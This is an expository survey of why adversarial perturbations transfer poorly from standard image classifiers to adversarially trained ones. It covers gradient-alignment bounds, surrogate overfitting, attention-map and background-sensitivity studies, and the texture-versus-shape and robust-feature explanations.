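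Adversarial training should reduce the size factor almost by construction, because it minimises the worst loss within the budget. To first order, that loss is $J(x, y) + \epsilon \|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient of the network being trained, so training penalises gradient size as well as the ordinary loss. A smaller gradient weakens every perturbation, whichever surrogate it came from and whatever part of the image the network relies on.

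There is less evidence on gradient direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared gradient angles on MNIST between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The gradients of two standard networks on the same image were somewhat correlated. After both networks trained on adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, the correlation was much weaker and they classified more of each other's adversarial examples correctly. Both networks were defended in the second comparison, so the result doesn't show how well a standard surrogate's gradient aligns with a defended target's.

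### Bounds from similarity and smoothness

The first-order account is an approximation, and *TRS* (2021) adds proven limits to it. The setting is a targeted attack with a limit $\epsilon$ on Euclidean length. Transfer counts as successful if both networks classify the clean image correctly and both give the attacker's label to the altered one. The probability of this is at most

$$\frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + \overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta \epsilon^2}$$

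The numerator is the sum of the two networks' average losses on clean data. $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network has for the attacker's label on a clean image, and $B$ is the greatest length of either network's gradient. $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any input and label. A network's gradient changes by at most $\beta d$ between two images a distance $d$ apart, so $\beta$ is smaller for a smoother network and zero for a linear loss.

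The square root comes from halving the angle between the two gradients. If that angle is $\theta$, the direction that aligns best with both lies halfway between them and has a cosine of $\cos(\theta/2) = \sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$ with each. This cosine is 1 for identical gradients and 0.71 for perpendicular ones, so the bracket falls only from 2 to 1.71.

Curvature can easily outweigh the effect of gradient alignment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let the average losses be 0.1 each, $\ell_{\min} = 5$ and $\epsilon B = 1.5$. With $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.5$, the upper bound on transfer is 13% for identical gradients and 10% for perpendicular ones. If the networks are less smooth, so that $\beta\epsilon^2 = 1.5$, the bound for perpendicular gradients rises to 21%. Actual transfer need not rise with it, but the guarantee is now weaker than the 13% for smoother networks with identical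 gradients. Two decision boundaries can lie close together even when the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, unless curvature is limited.

The lower bound has the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - \underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients at any input, and $C$ and $k$ are positive when the attack works well on the surrogate. More similar gradients therefore raise the guaranteed level of transfer. Roughness lowers $C$ and raises $k$, which moves the two bounds apart, so gradient similarity constrains transfer less.

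Both bounds use the most extreme cosine over all inputs, so a single unusual image can determine either one. The upper bound also requires a perturbation budget small enough to keep its denominator positive, so it gives no limit for large budgets.

The paper's defence is an ensemble whose members are trained to have perpendicular gradients and smooth losses. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0.0% accuracy under a 50-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of about 2.6. Adding a penalty on gradient size at the training images raised accuracy to 15.7%. The full method, which also penalises the largest gradients near those images, raised it to 50.5%.

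Making the gradients perpendicular was not enough by itself, which fits an argument by Adam and colleagues. They showed that an attacker with access to both networks can step along the average of their gradients and harm both at once. The benefit of smoothness is harder to interpret because the penalty shrinks each network's gradients, which protects each one separately, so these figures don't isolate an effect on transfer.

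### Overfitting to the surrogate

In an iterative attack, the linear account applies to each step separately:

$$J_t(x_T) - J_t(x_0) \approx \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} g_t(x_k)^\top \mathrm{sign}\big(g_s(x_k)\big)$$

Agreement between the two networks' gradients at the clean image guarantees only the first term. The later terms depend on images that the attack reached because the surrogate's loss on them was high, and the target's loss may have a different shape around those images.

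A network's gradient can change a great deal during an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) measured the gradient's average length on a standard ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. It rose eightfold, from 0.056 on clean images to 0.453 after a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4. Random noise left it almost unchanged at 0.057, so the attack had moved the images to where the loss was unusually steep.

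Ma and colleagues describe such an attack as overfitting. In their analogy with training, the surrogate corresponds to the training data, the perturbation to the learned parameters, and the target to the test data. They plotted both networks' losses around an image on which transfer had failed, and found that the perturbation was at a sharp peak in the surrogate's loss that was absent from the target's.

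Their remedy is to fine-tune the surrogate for one epoch so that its output probabilities match those of another, independently trained network. When that network was a ResNet-18, the average gradient length on attacked images fell from 0.453 to 0.171, and the attack's success rate against a standard Inception v3 rose from 36% to 55%. Gradient alignment with the ResNet-18 also rose, from 0.043 to 0.096, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a smoother surrogate from that of a better-aligned one.

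Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) showed in *S4ST* that overfitting is worse in targeted attacks. They found each image's 100 nearest neighbours among 1,000 images, first using the surrogate's internal features and then using another network's, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was 0.42 for clean images and 0.12 for attacked ones. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.10, so the attack removed nearly all of the shared structure. The other networks' own lists from before and after the attack still overlapped by 0.32, so the attack had rearranged their features far less than the surrogate's.

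Gradient alignment on clean images can miss this kind of failure. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) tracks surrogates during training. Their gradient alignment with the targets jumped after epoch 30, just as transfer improved. In many cases, alignment then stayed level after transfer began to decline.

A surrogate network's gradient at any one image comes partly from small, rapid oscillations in its loss, which are largely peculiar to that network. Averaging the gradient over several randomly perturbed copies of the image reduces this noise. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that, across 5,000 images, the averaged gradient aligned better with the target's gradient than the plain gradient did.

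Overfitting to the surrogate explains many failures between standard networks, but not why defended targets resist so much better. LGV uses 40 sets of surrogate weights, so it depends less on the peculiarities of any one set. If overfitting to one set were the main obstacle, LGV should have narrowed the gap, but in experiments by Djilani and colleagues it did little better than simpler attacks on adversarially trained targets.

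### Robustness and misdirection

A transferred perturbation can fail because the target is robust on that image, meaning that no perturbation within the budget would fool it. It can also fail through misdirection, when some perturbation within the budget would fool the target but the surrogate's gradient doesn't lead to it. In the four-pixel example, suppose the budget is 1 and the defended target changes its label once its loss has risen by 2. The white-box step raises the loss by 2.2 and works, while the transferred step raises it by 1.2 and fails because of misdirection. If the label needed a rise of 3 to change, both steps would fail because the target would be robust on that image.

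Transfer attacks can't succeed more often than an ideal white-box attack with the same perturbation budget, because the white-box attacker could also find any transferred perturbation that works. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the limit measured with AutoAttack is about 44%, while pure transfer attacks succeed only 1% to 3% of the time.

Strictly, the ceiling is the success rate of the best possible attack, which any real attack can only underestimate, sometimes by a lot. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* includes a CIFAR-10 network trained on fast-gradient-sign images that kept 95.1% accuracy under a white-box fast-gradient-sign attack but only 53.7% when the same attack was transferred from a standard network, a sign of gradient masking. Underestimating the ceiling doesn't weaken the argument about the ResNet-50, though. If AutoAttack missed some working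 perturbations, the true ceiling is above 44% and transfer attacks fall even further short of it.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* also has results for a standard target, which make a useful comparison. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 8. The surrogate is a standard network with the same architecture as the targets.

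| Target | Clean images | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained against PGD | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% |

On the standard target, the transfer attack did slightly better than the white-box attack. On the defended target, the white-box attack lowered accuracy by 37 points, while the transfer attack lowered it by 1.3. Perturbations from a separate network that had also been trained against PGD lowered it by 23 points, so many of the perturbations that work against the defended target are not specific to one network.

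The ceiling doesn't show that a standard surrogate's gradient is more misdirected for defended targets than for standard ones. Suppose a label changes once the loss rises by 1, the budget is 4, and the surrogate's step captures 5% of the white-box maximum on both targets. Let the sum $\|g_t\|_1$ be 10 for the standard target and 0.4 for the defended one. The maximum is the budget times this sum, so the step raises the loss by 2 on the standard target, which changes the label, and by only 0.08 on the defended one, which does not.

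The white-box attack raises the standard target's loss by 40 and the defended target's by 1.6, enough to fool both. The transferred step achieves only 5% of each increase, or 2 and 0.08, and fools only the standard target. The standard target is so sensitive that 5% of the maximum increase is enough to fool it, while the defended target needs nearly all of its maximum.

Two standard networks can share many adversarial examples even when their gradients are barely aligned. Ma and colleagues measured an alignment of only 0.043 between ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, although this is about 17 times what random directions would typically give for images of 224 by 224 pixels. Yet before any fine-tuning, 44.5% of the perturbations that fooled the ResNet-50 also fooled the ResNet-18.

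The gap on defended targets could therefore arise because the surrogate's gradient is misaligned with the target's, as any two networks' gradients are, and the target's gradient is smaller. To show that defended networks are misaligned in some further way, a study would have to compare how well a surrogate's gradient aligns with those of standard and defended targets on the same images, preferably along the whole path of the attack.

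Any explanation based on image regions has to account for the fact that sign attacks use only the sign of the gradient, not its size. If the surrogate's gradient is concentrated on a tower in the image and the target's on a building, a sign attack still changes the building by the full budget. The attack loses its effect on the building only if the surrogate's signs there are wrong for the target, which is plausible where the surrogate's gradient is weak and mostly noise.

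## Do defended classifiers look at different parts of the image?

Some adversarially trained networks depend more on an image's background than standard networks do. But the heat maps behind the original claim are poor evidence of this, and little evidence links this dependence to failed transfer.

Dong and colleagues supported the claim in 2019 with a single figure. It shows class activation maps for three standard networks (Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) and four defences: ensemble adversarial training, Liao and colleagues' denoiser, random resizing and padding, and a method that compresses or smooths the image before classification. The standard networks have similar maps, and the defences have different ones.

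This is a comparison by eye, and the paper gives no overlap score or count of images on which the pattern holds. The caption says only that the difference in regions could affect transfer, but the introduction attributes the defences' resistance largely to that difference.

In their explanation, the attacker computes the perturbation for one image on one surrogate, so it is closely tied to the surrogate's discriminative region, or to its gradient, at that image. Other standard networks rely on much the same region, so the perturbation often works on them too. A defended network relies on a different region, either because it trained on different data or because it receives a transformed image. The perturbation then mostly disturbs evidence the defended network doesn't use, so the label stays the same.

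It is one hypothesis that defended classifiers use different regions of the image than standard classifiers do, and another that they have different gradients. Two networks can have very different gradients inside the same region, and even standard networks that share many adversarial examples have barely aligned gradients. A difference in gradients alone would therefore not show that the networks use different parts of the image.

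For sign attacks, the region version also requires the surrogate's signs to match the target's less well outside the surrogate's region than inside it. If they matched equally well everywhere, a shift of region would make no difference. Suppose the signs agree on 60% of the target's gradient size inside the region and on 51% outside it. If 80% of the target's gradient size lies inside, the transferred step achieves about 16% of the white-box maximum. If only 20% lies inside, it achieves about 6%, so the shift of region would cut the damage to roughly a third.

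Liao and colleagues' denoiser, one of the four defences, fits the explanation badly. They trained it to preserve the classifier's late activations, which are used to build class activation maps, so one would expect its map for a clean photograph to look much like the standard network's. The difference in the figure is surprising, and may be specific to that picture.

### Scoring the maps against the object

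Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared standard and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures, using nine kinds of attention map. For each architecture they chose 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both versions labelled correctly, so the two versions' maps explain the same label, unlike the maps for the cinema photograph. They left out photographs with more than one marked object or with an object whose bounding box filled more than half the frame.

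Three of the methods use input gradients: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel adds to the score. Two others are CAM and Grad-CAM. The other four hide or blur parts of the picture and record how the score changes.

The study measures how well a map finds the object in two ways. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. In the box test, which is stricter, a second box is drawn around the map's high values. The map passes if the area this box shares with the hand-drawn one, divided by the area the two cover together, is above 0.5. This ratio is known as intersection over union.

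The table gives the percentage of images that pass the pointing game.

| Architecture | Grad-CAM, standard | Grad-CAM, defended | Gradient, standard | Gradient, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64.5 | 68.3 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 92.7 | 90.9 | 76.4 | 85.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 64.5 | 86.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 79.1 | 83.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 66.2 | 86.0 |

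Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference between standard and defended networks for CAM and Grad-CAM, and described the maps as visually similar for most images. For the gradient methods, the defended networks did significantly better on both measures.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2019 figure. If defended networks resisted transfer because they used different regions of the image, the better-defended networks should have the more unusual maps. The defended networks in this study were trained against PGD, which is a stronger defence than ensemble adversarial training. Under a white-box attack, the defended ResNet-50 kept 36% accuracy and the standard one 0.35%, yet their class activation maps look alike. "Visually similar" is a judgement by eye, as in the 2019 comparison, but it comes from a much larger set of maps.

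The difference in gradient maps may come more from noise than from the networks responding to different parts of the image. A standard network's gradient varies sharply from pixel to pixel, and one stray pixel outside the box is enough to fail the pointing game. The box test uses more of the map, and the defended ResNet-50 still leads by 54% to 36%. But scattered high values can distort the box in that test too. Blurring both gradient maps before scoring them would show how much of the gap remains.

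The methods that hide or blur parts of the picture show no significant difference as a group between defended and undefended classifiers, partly because the direction of the difference depends on the method. On the box test, RISE, which covers random parts of the picture, scores 4 to 18 points higher on the defended version of every architecture. The two methods that search for the best area to blur score lower on the defended version every time, though sometimes only slightly.

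### Measuring the overlap between two maps

Both of the study's measures compare a network's map with the object, but the region hypothesis is about how different networks' maps compare with each other. Two maps can match the object equally well and still have little in common.

Suppose a photograph of a dog produces an 8 by 8 map on each of two networks. The dog fills a block of 20 cells, five rows high and four columns wide. For each network, we keep the 12 cells with the highest values. On the standard network, these are the top three rows of the block, which cover the head and shoulders. On the defended network, they are the bottom three rows, which cover the belly and legs.

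| Comparison | Cells in common | Cells in either | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network's map and the dog | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Defended network's map and the dog | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |
| The two networks' maps | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |

Both maps pass both tests with identical scores, but they share only one row of cells. If the defended network's map had covered the head and shoulders, as the other network's map does, its scores against the dog would have been the same and the overlap between the networks would have been 1. Equal localisation scores are therefore compatible with the 2019 figure, although they rule out a large general shift from the object to its surroundings, at least as measured by class activation maps.

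*Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (Wu, Sang and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of overlap for a different purpose, to compare Grad-CAM maps of the clean and attacked versions of an image on a single standard Inception v3. The comparison covered 38,245 photographs that the network labelled correctly. Keeping the same number of cells from each map prevents a broad map from scoring well just because it covers more of the image.

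Overlap also rises with the number of cells kept, even for unrelated maps. If each map kept $k$ of 64 cells at random, two maps would share $k^2/64$ cells on average, and their intersection over union would be about $k/(128-k)$. The table shows this chance level beside Wu and colleagues' averages.

| Cells kept | Chance level | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
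| 10 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The map moved further when the attack succeeded than when it failed. The perturbation may have fooled the network by changing which parts of the image it relied on. Alternatively, any change to the network's late activations that is large enough to change the label may also change the map, because the map is built from those activations.

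A study could test the region hypothesis by computing the same overlap between networks, for the same image and label, with pairs of standard networks as the baseline. If the hypothesis is right, the overlap should be clearly lower when one network in the pair is defended, and adversarial examples should transfer less on the images where the overlap is lowest. The transfer comparison should use only images on which a white-box attack fools the defended network, to exclude images on which that network is simply robust.

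### Damaging the background instead of drawing a map

A more direct test of whether a network uses part of a picture is to damage that part and see whether accuracy falls. Standard classifiers do use backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), deliberately misleading changes to the background alone could fool them on 87.5% of images.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared how noise in the object and noise in the background affect standard and defended networks. They collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs and sorted the photographs into ten broad classes, such as ship, bird and truck. Each network kept its original features but received a new final layer for these classes. The researchers then added random noise to either the object or the background of each test image, at seven strengths.

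Some networks tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls, so the measure has to allow for that. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar{a}$ the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores 0.33. A network with 65% and 55% scores 0.13, so it depends less on the object relative to the background than the first network does.

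Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group, well below standard ResNets. The perturbation budget used in training made little difference. The result was nearly the same when the noise had equal Euclidean length in both regions, which guards against bias towards the larger region. When the experimenters painted the background grey instead of adding noise, the adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy.

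All the defended networks in that experiment were trained against perturbations with a limited Euclidean length. Most defended targets in transfer studies were instead trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested both kinds of limit on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with five budgets for each kind, for a total of 20 defended networks.

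Two of the datasets contain images of objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 measures accuracy when the background comes from the object's own class and when it is random. In Waterbirds, most training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the test measures accuracy on both matching and mismatched backgrounds. A larger gap between the two accuracies means that a network depends more on the background.

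| Test | Trained with a length limit | Trained with a limit per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, larger gap than the standard network | 9 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, larger gap than the standard network | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Noise test, ten broad classes | relies more on background | relies more on background |
| Noise test, 1,000 ImageNet classes | relies more on background | no such effect |

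The change can be large. With random backgrounds, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy, while the ResNet-50 trained with the largest length limit lost 18.9%. But for networks trained with a limit per pixel value, five or six out of ten is close to chance.

A third dataset, ObjectNet, contains photographs of household objects in people's homes. Adversarially trained networks did worse on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict, which did not happen on images with added blur or noise. But ObjectNet also varies the objects' angle and position, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

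### Why the kind of limit matters

A linear predictor shows why the two kinds of training differ. The gradient of its output with respect to the input is its weight vector, $\theta$. Adversarial training therefore favours a small Euclidean length $\|\theta\|_2$ when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, and a small sum of absolute weights $\|\theta\|_1$ when the change to each input value is limited.

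Suppose a feature of the object predicts the label, and a feature of the background always has the same value as the object feature. A classifier that puts all its weight on the object has weights $(1, 0)$, and one that splits the weight equally has weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and makes the same predictions. Splitting the weight reduces the Euclidean length of the weights from 1 to 0.71, so an attacker with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation can change the classifier's output by 29% less. It doesn't weaken an attacker with a limit on the change to each value, because the weights still sum to 1.

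Now suppose the background feature varies three times as much as the object feature. It needs only a third of the weight to contribute the same amount, so the weights become $(0.5, 0.17)$ and their sum falls to 0.67. Sharing now helps against both attackers. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi derived the same pattern for linear regression, where the background feature is only correlated with the object feature. They suspect it explains the mixed noise results. With ten broad classes, backgrounds differ a lot between classes, so an attacker needs a large change to make one resemble another, but with 1,000 classes many backgrounds are nearly alike and a small change may be enough.

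Another experiment used CIFAR-10 images with a slight colour tint that partly predicted the class. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the trained network was under a white-box attack on images with the same tints. So relying on different evidence can make the network itself more robust. A shift to different image regions could therefore weaken transfer by helping to make the target robust, even if it doesn't misdirect the surrogate's gradient.

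For the defended targets most relevant here, the background tests only modestly support the region hypothesis. They found a change in how much the background matters, but the networks in the ten-class noise test still relied more on the object than on the background on average. Neither of the two studies by Moayeri and colleagues measured transfer.

### How far to trust a heat map

The evidence so far is mixed. Class activation maps find the object about equally well on standard and defended networks, while gradient maps find it more often on defended networks. Tests that damage the image show that defended networks depend more on the background, at least after training with a length limit.

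Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found this conflict within one set of networks. The average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and object outlines was similar across models, despite the large differences in the noise test. They conclude that such maps may not show everything a model is sensitive to. This weakens Nourelahi and colleagues' result as evidence against the region hypothesis, and also weakens the 2019 figure, because Grad-CAM can evidently fail to show a difference that exists.

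Part of the trouble is that Grad-CAM explains one class score, while the network's decision depends on the differences between scores. Suppose some quantity $h(x)$, which depends on the image, is added to every class score:

$$\tilde{y}^c = y^c + h(x) \quad \text{for every class } c$$

Adding the same function $h$ of the image to every class score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the probabilities and the label stay the same. But the gradient of each score now includes the gradient of $h$, which changes the Grad-CAM map for every class. If $h$ responds to the edges of the picture, Grad-CAM can highlight the edges even though they don't affect the label.

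Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained networks to produce misleading maps of this general kind. Their training target for a 7 by 7 map marks 28 cells around the border and leaves the centre empty. They report that networks can keep their accuracy while their maps move to such meaningless regions. They fine-tuned standard ImageNet networks for one epoch.

Their remedy is to compute the map from the class score minus the average of the other classes' scores, which cancels out anything that all the scores share. Piland and colleagues found that this version could reproduce the ordinary Grad-CAM maps on unmanipulated networks.

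That last finding makes the problem less worrying, since it suggests that ordinary training does not produce large shared terms. Adversarial training is not designed to produce misleading maps either. But it changes a network a good deal, and the corrected method would be an easy way to check any comparison of standard and defended networks. If their ordinary maps differed and their corrected maps did not, the difference would be unrelated to the networks' decisions.

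Deletion and insertion tests can't fairly compare maps from a standard network with maps from a defended one, because the scores also reflect how confident each network is. The deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how the network's confidence falls. The insertion test adds those pixels to a blank image instead. When Nourelahi and colleagues ran both tests, the defended networks' maps scored better on deletion and the standard networks' maps scored better on insertion, mostly because the defended networks were less confident. The standard ResNet-50 gave its label an average probability of 0.89, and the defended one 0.56. A network with low confidence has a low curve in both tests, which counts as good for deletion and bad for insertion. Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the deletion score.

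### Convolutional networks and transformers

Standard networks with different architectures may also rely on different regions, so comparing them is another way to judge how much a difference in region hinders an attacker. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM maps across convolutional networks and vision transformers in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*. They report that convolutional networks share many high-scoring areas, while transformers' high-scoring areas are often elsewhere.

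They supported this with a masking test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They took the areas that Grad-CAM marked as important for a ResNet-18, replaced them with random noise, and gave the pictures to other networks. As the masks grew, accuracy fell by up to 30% on convolutional networks but by no more than 10% on transformers.

Transformers could lose less accuracy because they use different areas of the image, but they also tolerate noise better in general. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found this greater tolerance in their own noise test, where transformers also became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise grew stronger. Masking a random area of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from general tolerance. It would also help to mask the areas transformers use and test convolutional networks, which should lose less accuracy than transformers if the two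 really use different areas.

Zou and colleagues used this idea in an attack. At each step, it combines ordinary surrogate gradients with gradients computed after covering the surrogate's important areas with noise. On ImageNet it beat two earlier attacks that also use several surrogates, by averages of 15.0% and 9.6%. This is some evidence that the neglected areas contain useful gradients, but the attack also rescales gradients inside the surrogates, so some of its advantage may come from that.

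If transformers do rely on different regions, Liang and colleagues' results against both kinds of target suggest that this difference reduces an attack's success much less than adversarial training does. For region alone to explain the gap, a defended network would need to differ from its surrogate in the regions it uses far more than a transformer does. The class activation maps of standard and defended ResNet-50s are similar and show no such difference.

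## Do defended classifiers rely on different features in the same places?

Defended classifiers probably do rely on different features from standard classifiers in the same places. In this literature, a feature is any quantity a network computes from the image and uses as evidence for a label. Several experiments found that adversarially trained networks depend more on outlines and large shapes than standard networks do, and less on fine texture. A class activation map would usually not show this difference. With a 14 by 14 grid on a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a network that responds to a dog's silhouette and one that responds to its fur can produce much the same map.

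### Gradient maps of the same object

Gradient maps have a value for every pixel, so they can separate an outline from the texture inside it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew loss gradients for standard and PGD-trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The standard networks' maps looked like noise, while the PGD-trained networks' maps followed edges and other features a person would notice. The researchers only scaled the maps and clipped extreme values. They call these experiments "only exploratory", and the evidence consists of example pictures.

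They also followed the gradients much further than an ordinary attack does. For the ImageNet photographs, the budget was about 64, fifty times the budget used in training. Pictures altered using the gradients of adversarially trained networks often looked like members of another class, while those altered using the gradients of standard networks looked like noisy versions of the original.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, made sensitivity maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image (they used 100). The adversarially trained networks' maps were sparse and followed the contours of objects. The standard networks' maps were noisier, even on images reduced almost to pure black and white.

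Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, came closest to showing that defended classifiers rely on different features in the same places. They used guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers. Both of their ResNet-50 networks responded to the main object, but the adversarially trained one did not respond to fine texture such as an insect's wing or a dog's hair.

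Guided backpropagation is disputed, though. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, cite a proof that it partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's decision. Itazuri and colleagues confirmed that their maps changed when the network's parameters changed, so comparing the maps of two networks provides some information.

The most recent comparison, by Awad and colleagues, also has the least evidence. They computed integrated gradients for a standard and an adversarially trained DenseNet121, but describe only one photograph, of an ostrich. The adversarially trained network's map marked the head, body and legs, while the standard network's map marked feather texture and patches of background. They did not quantify the difference. The background patches also suggest that the networks relied partly on different regions, with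 the standard network relying more on the background. Moayeri and colleagues found the opposite in their noise tests, where adversarially trained networks relied more on the background.

### Tests that remove texture or shape

Zhang and Zhu tested the same idea without gradients, by damaging either the texture or the shape in test images and measuring accuracy. They used ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, which has about 30,000 photographs of objects, and on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 by 64 pixels. They did not train any of the networks on damaged images.

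The stylised images are photographs repainted in the style of a random painting, which replaces the texture but keeps the large shapes. Saturation pushes each pixel value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards one of the two ends:

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

At $p = 2$ the image is unchanged. At $p = 1024$, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.998 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.002, which leaves little texture but preserves many contours. Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces, which breaks up the shape but preserves local texture.

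The table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, on images it labelled correctly before they were damaged. The undertrained network is a standard one with clean accuracy close to that of the defended network, which helps separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy.

| Test | Standard | Standard, undertrained | Trained against PGD at a budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
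| Caltech-256, stylised | 16.8 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Caltech-256, saturated ($p = 1024$) | 20.0 | 23.1 | 51.9 |
| Caltech-256, shuffled 2 × 2 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 58.1 |
| Caltech-256, shuffled 4 × 4 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 20.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, stylised | 7.3 | 7.2 | 18.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, saturated ($p = 1024$) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shuffled 2 × 2 | 66.7 | 59.2 | 41.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shuffled 4 × 4 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 16.1 |

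The defended network did better whenever the texture was damaged and worse whenever the shape was. Saturation gave the clearest result, because lower accuracy alone gave the undertrained network almost no advantage. The shuffling result is less clear, because on Caltech-256 with a 4 by 4 grid, the undertrained network shows more than half of the fall from 51.5% to 20.1%. Much of that fall may therefore not come from adversarial training.

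On some tests, a network's preference for shape is only loosely related to its robustness. On Caltech-256, a network trained at a budget of 1 classified 22.1% of the stylised images correctly, slightly more than one trained at a budget of 8. Under a white-box attack at a budget of 8, however, the first network's accuracy was only 1.7%, while the second's was 31.2%. A Tiny ImageNet network trained against single-step attacks had essentially no white-box robustness, but it still classified 15.1% of stylised images correctly, twice the standard network's figure. It classified only 5.8% of saturated images correctly.

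Itazuri and colleagues ran similar tests on full ImageNet, using weaker adversarial training with a single gradient step and a budget of about 1.3. Their defended ResNet-50 was less accurate than the standard network on clean images (71.5% against 75.8%) but more accurate on stylised ones (11.1% against 6.9%). It also became more accurate than the standard network when they applied a median filter repeatedly, which removes weak edges and keeps strong ones.

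Gaussian blur didn't have this effect. Both networks lost accuracy, and the standard one stayed ahead by about the same margin. Itazuri and colleagues attribute this to blur also softening strong edges, including the silhouettes that the defended network relies on. Zhang and Zhu got a very different result when they removed fine detail with a Fourier filter. Their PGD-trained network classified 71.1% of the Caltech-256 images correctly, against 15.8% for the standard one. The two studies used different filters, datasets and strengths of training, and any of these could account for the disagreement.

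### Robust and non-robust features

Texture and shape are human categories, and the patterns a network uses need not fit either. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, sort features by how they behave under attack instead. For a task with two classes, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ be any function of the image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

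$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge u \quad \text{for some } u > 0$$

It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and the worst perturbation lowers the first to 0.4 and the second to −0.9. The first feature is robust because it still points to the correct class. The second is useful but non-robust, since the perturbation makes it point to the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favors one over the other, because both predict the label equally well on clean images.

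The definition depends on the budget, so a feature that is robust at a budget of 4 may not be robust at 16. It doesn't depend on where in the image the feature is. A non-robust feature can lie in the background or on the object, so the hypothesis is compatible with classifiers relying on the same regions or different ones.

To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels looked wrong. For example, they would slightly perturb a photograph of a dog until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave all images from the same class the same wrong label. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

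| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
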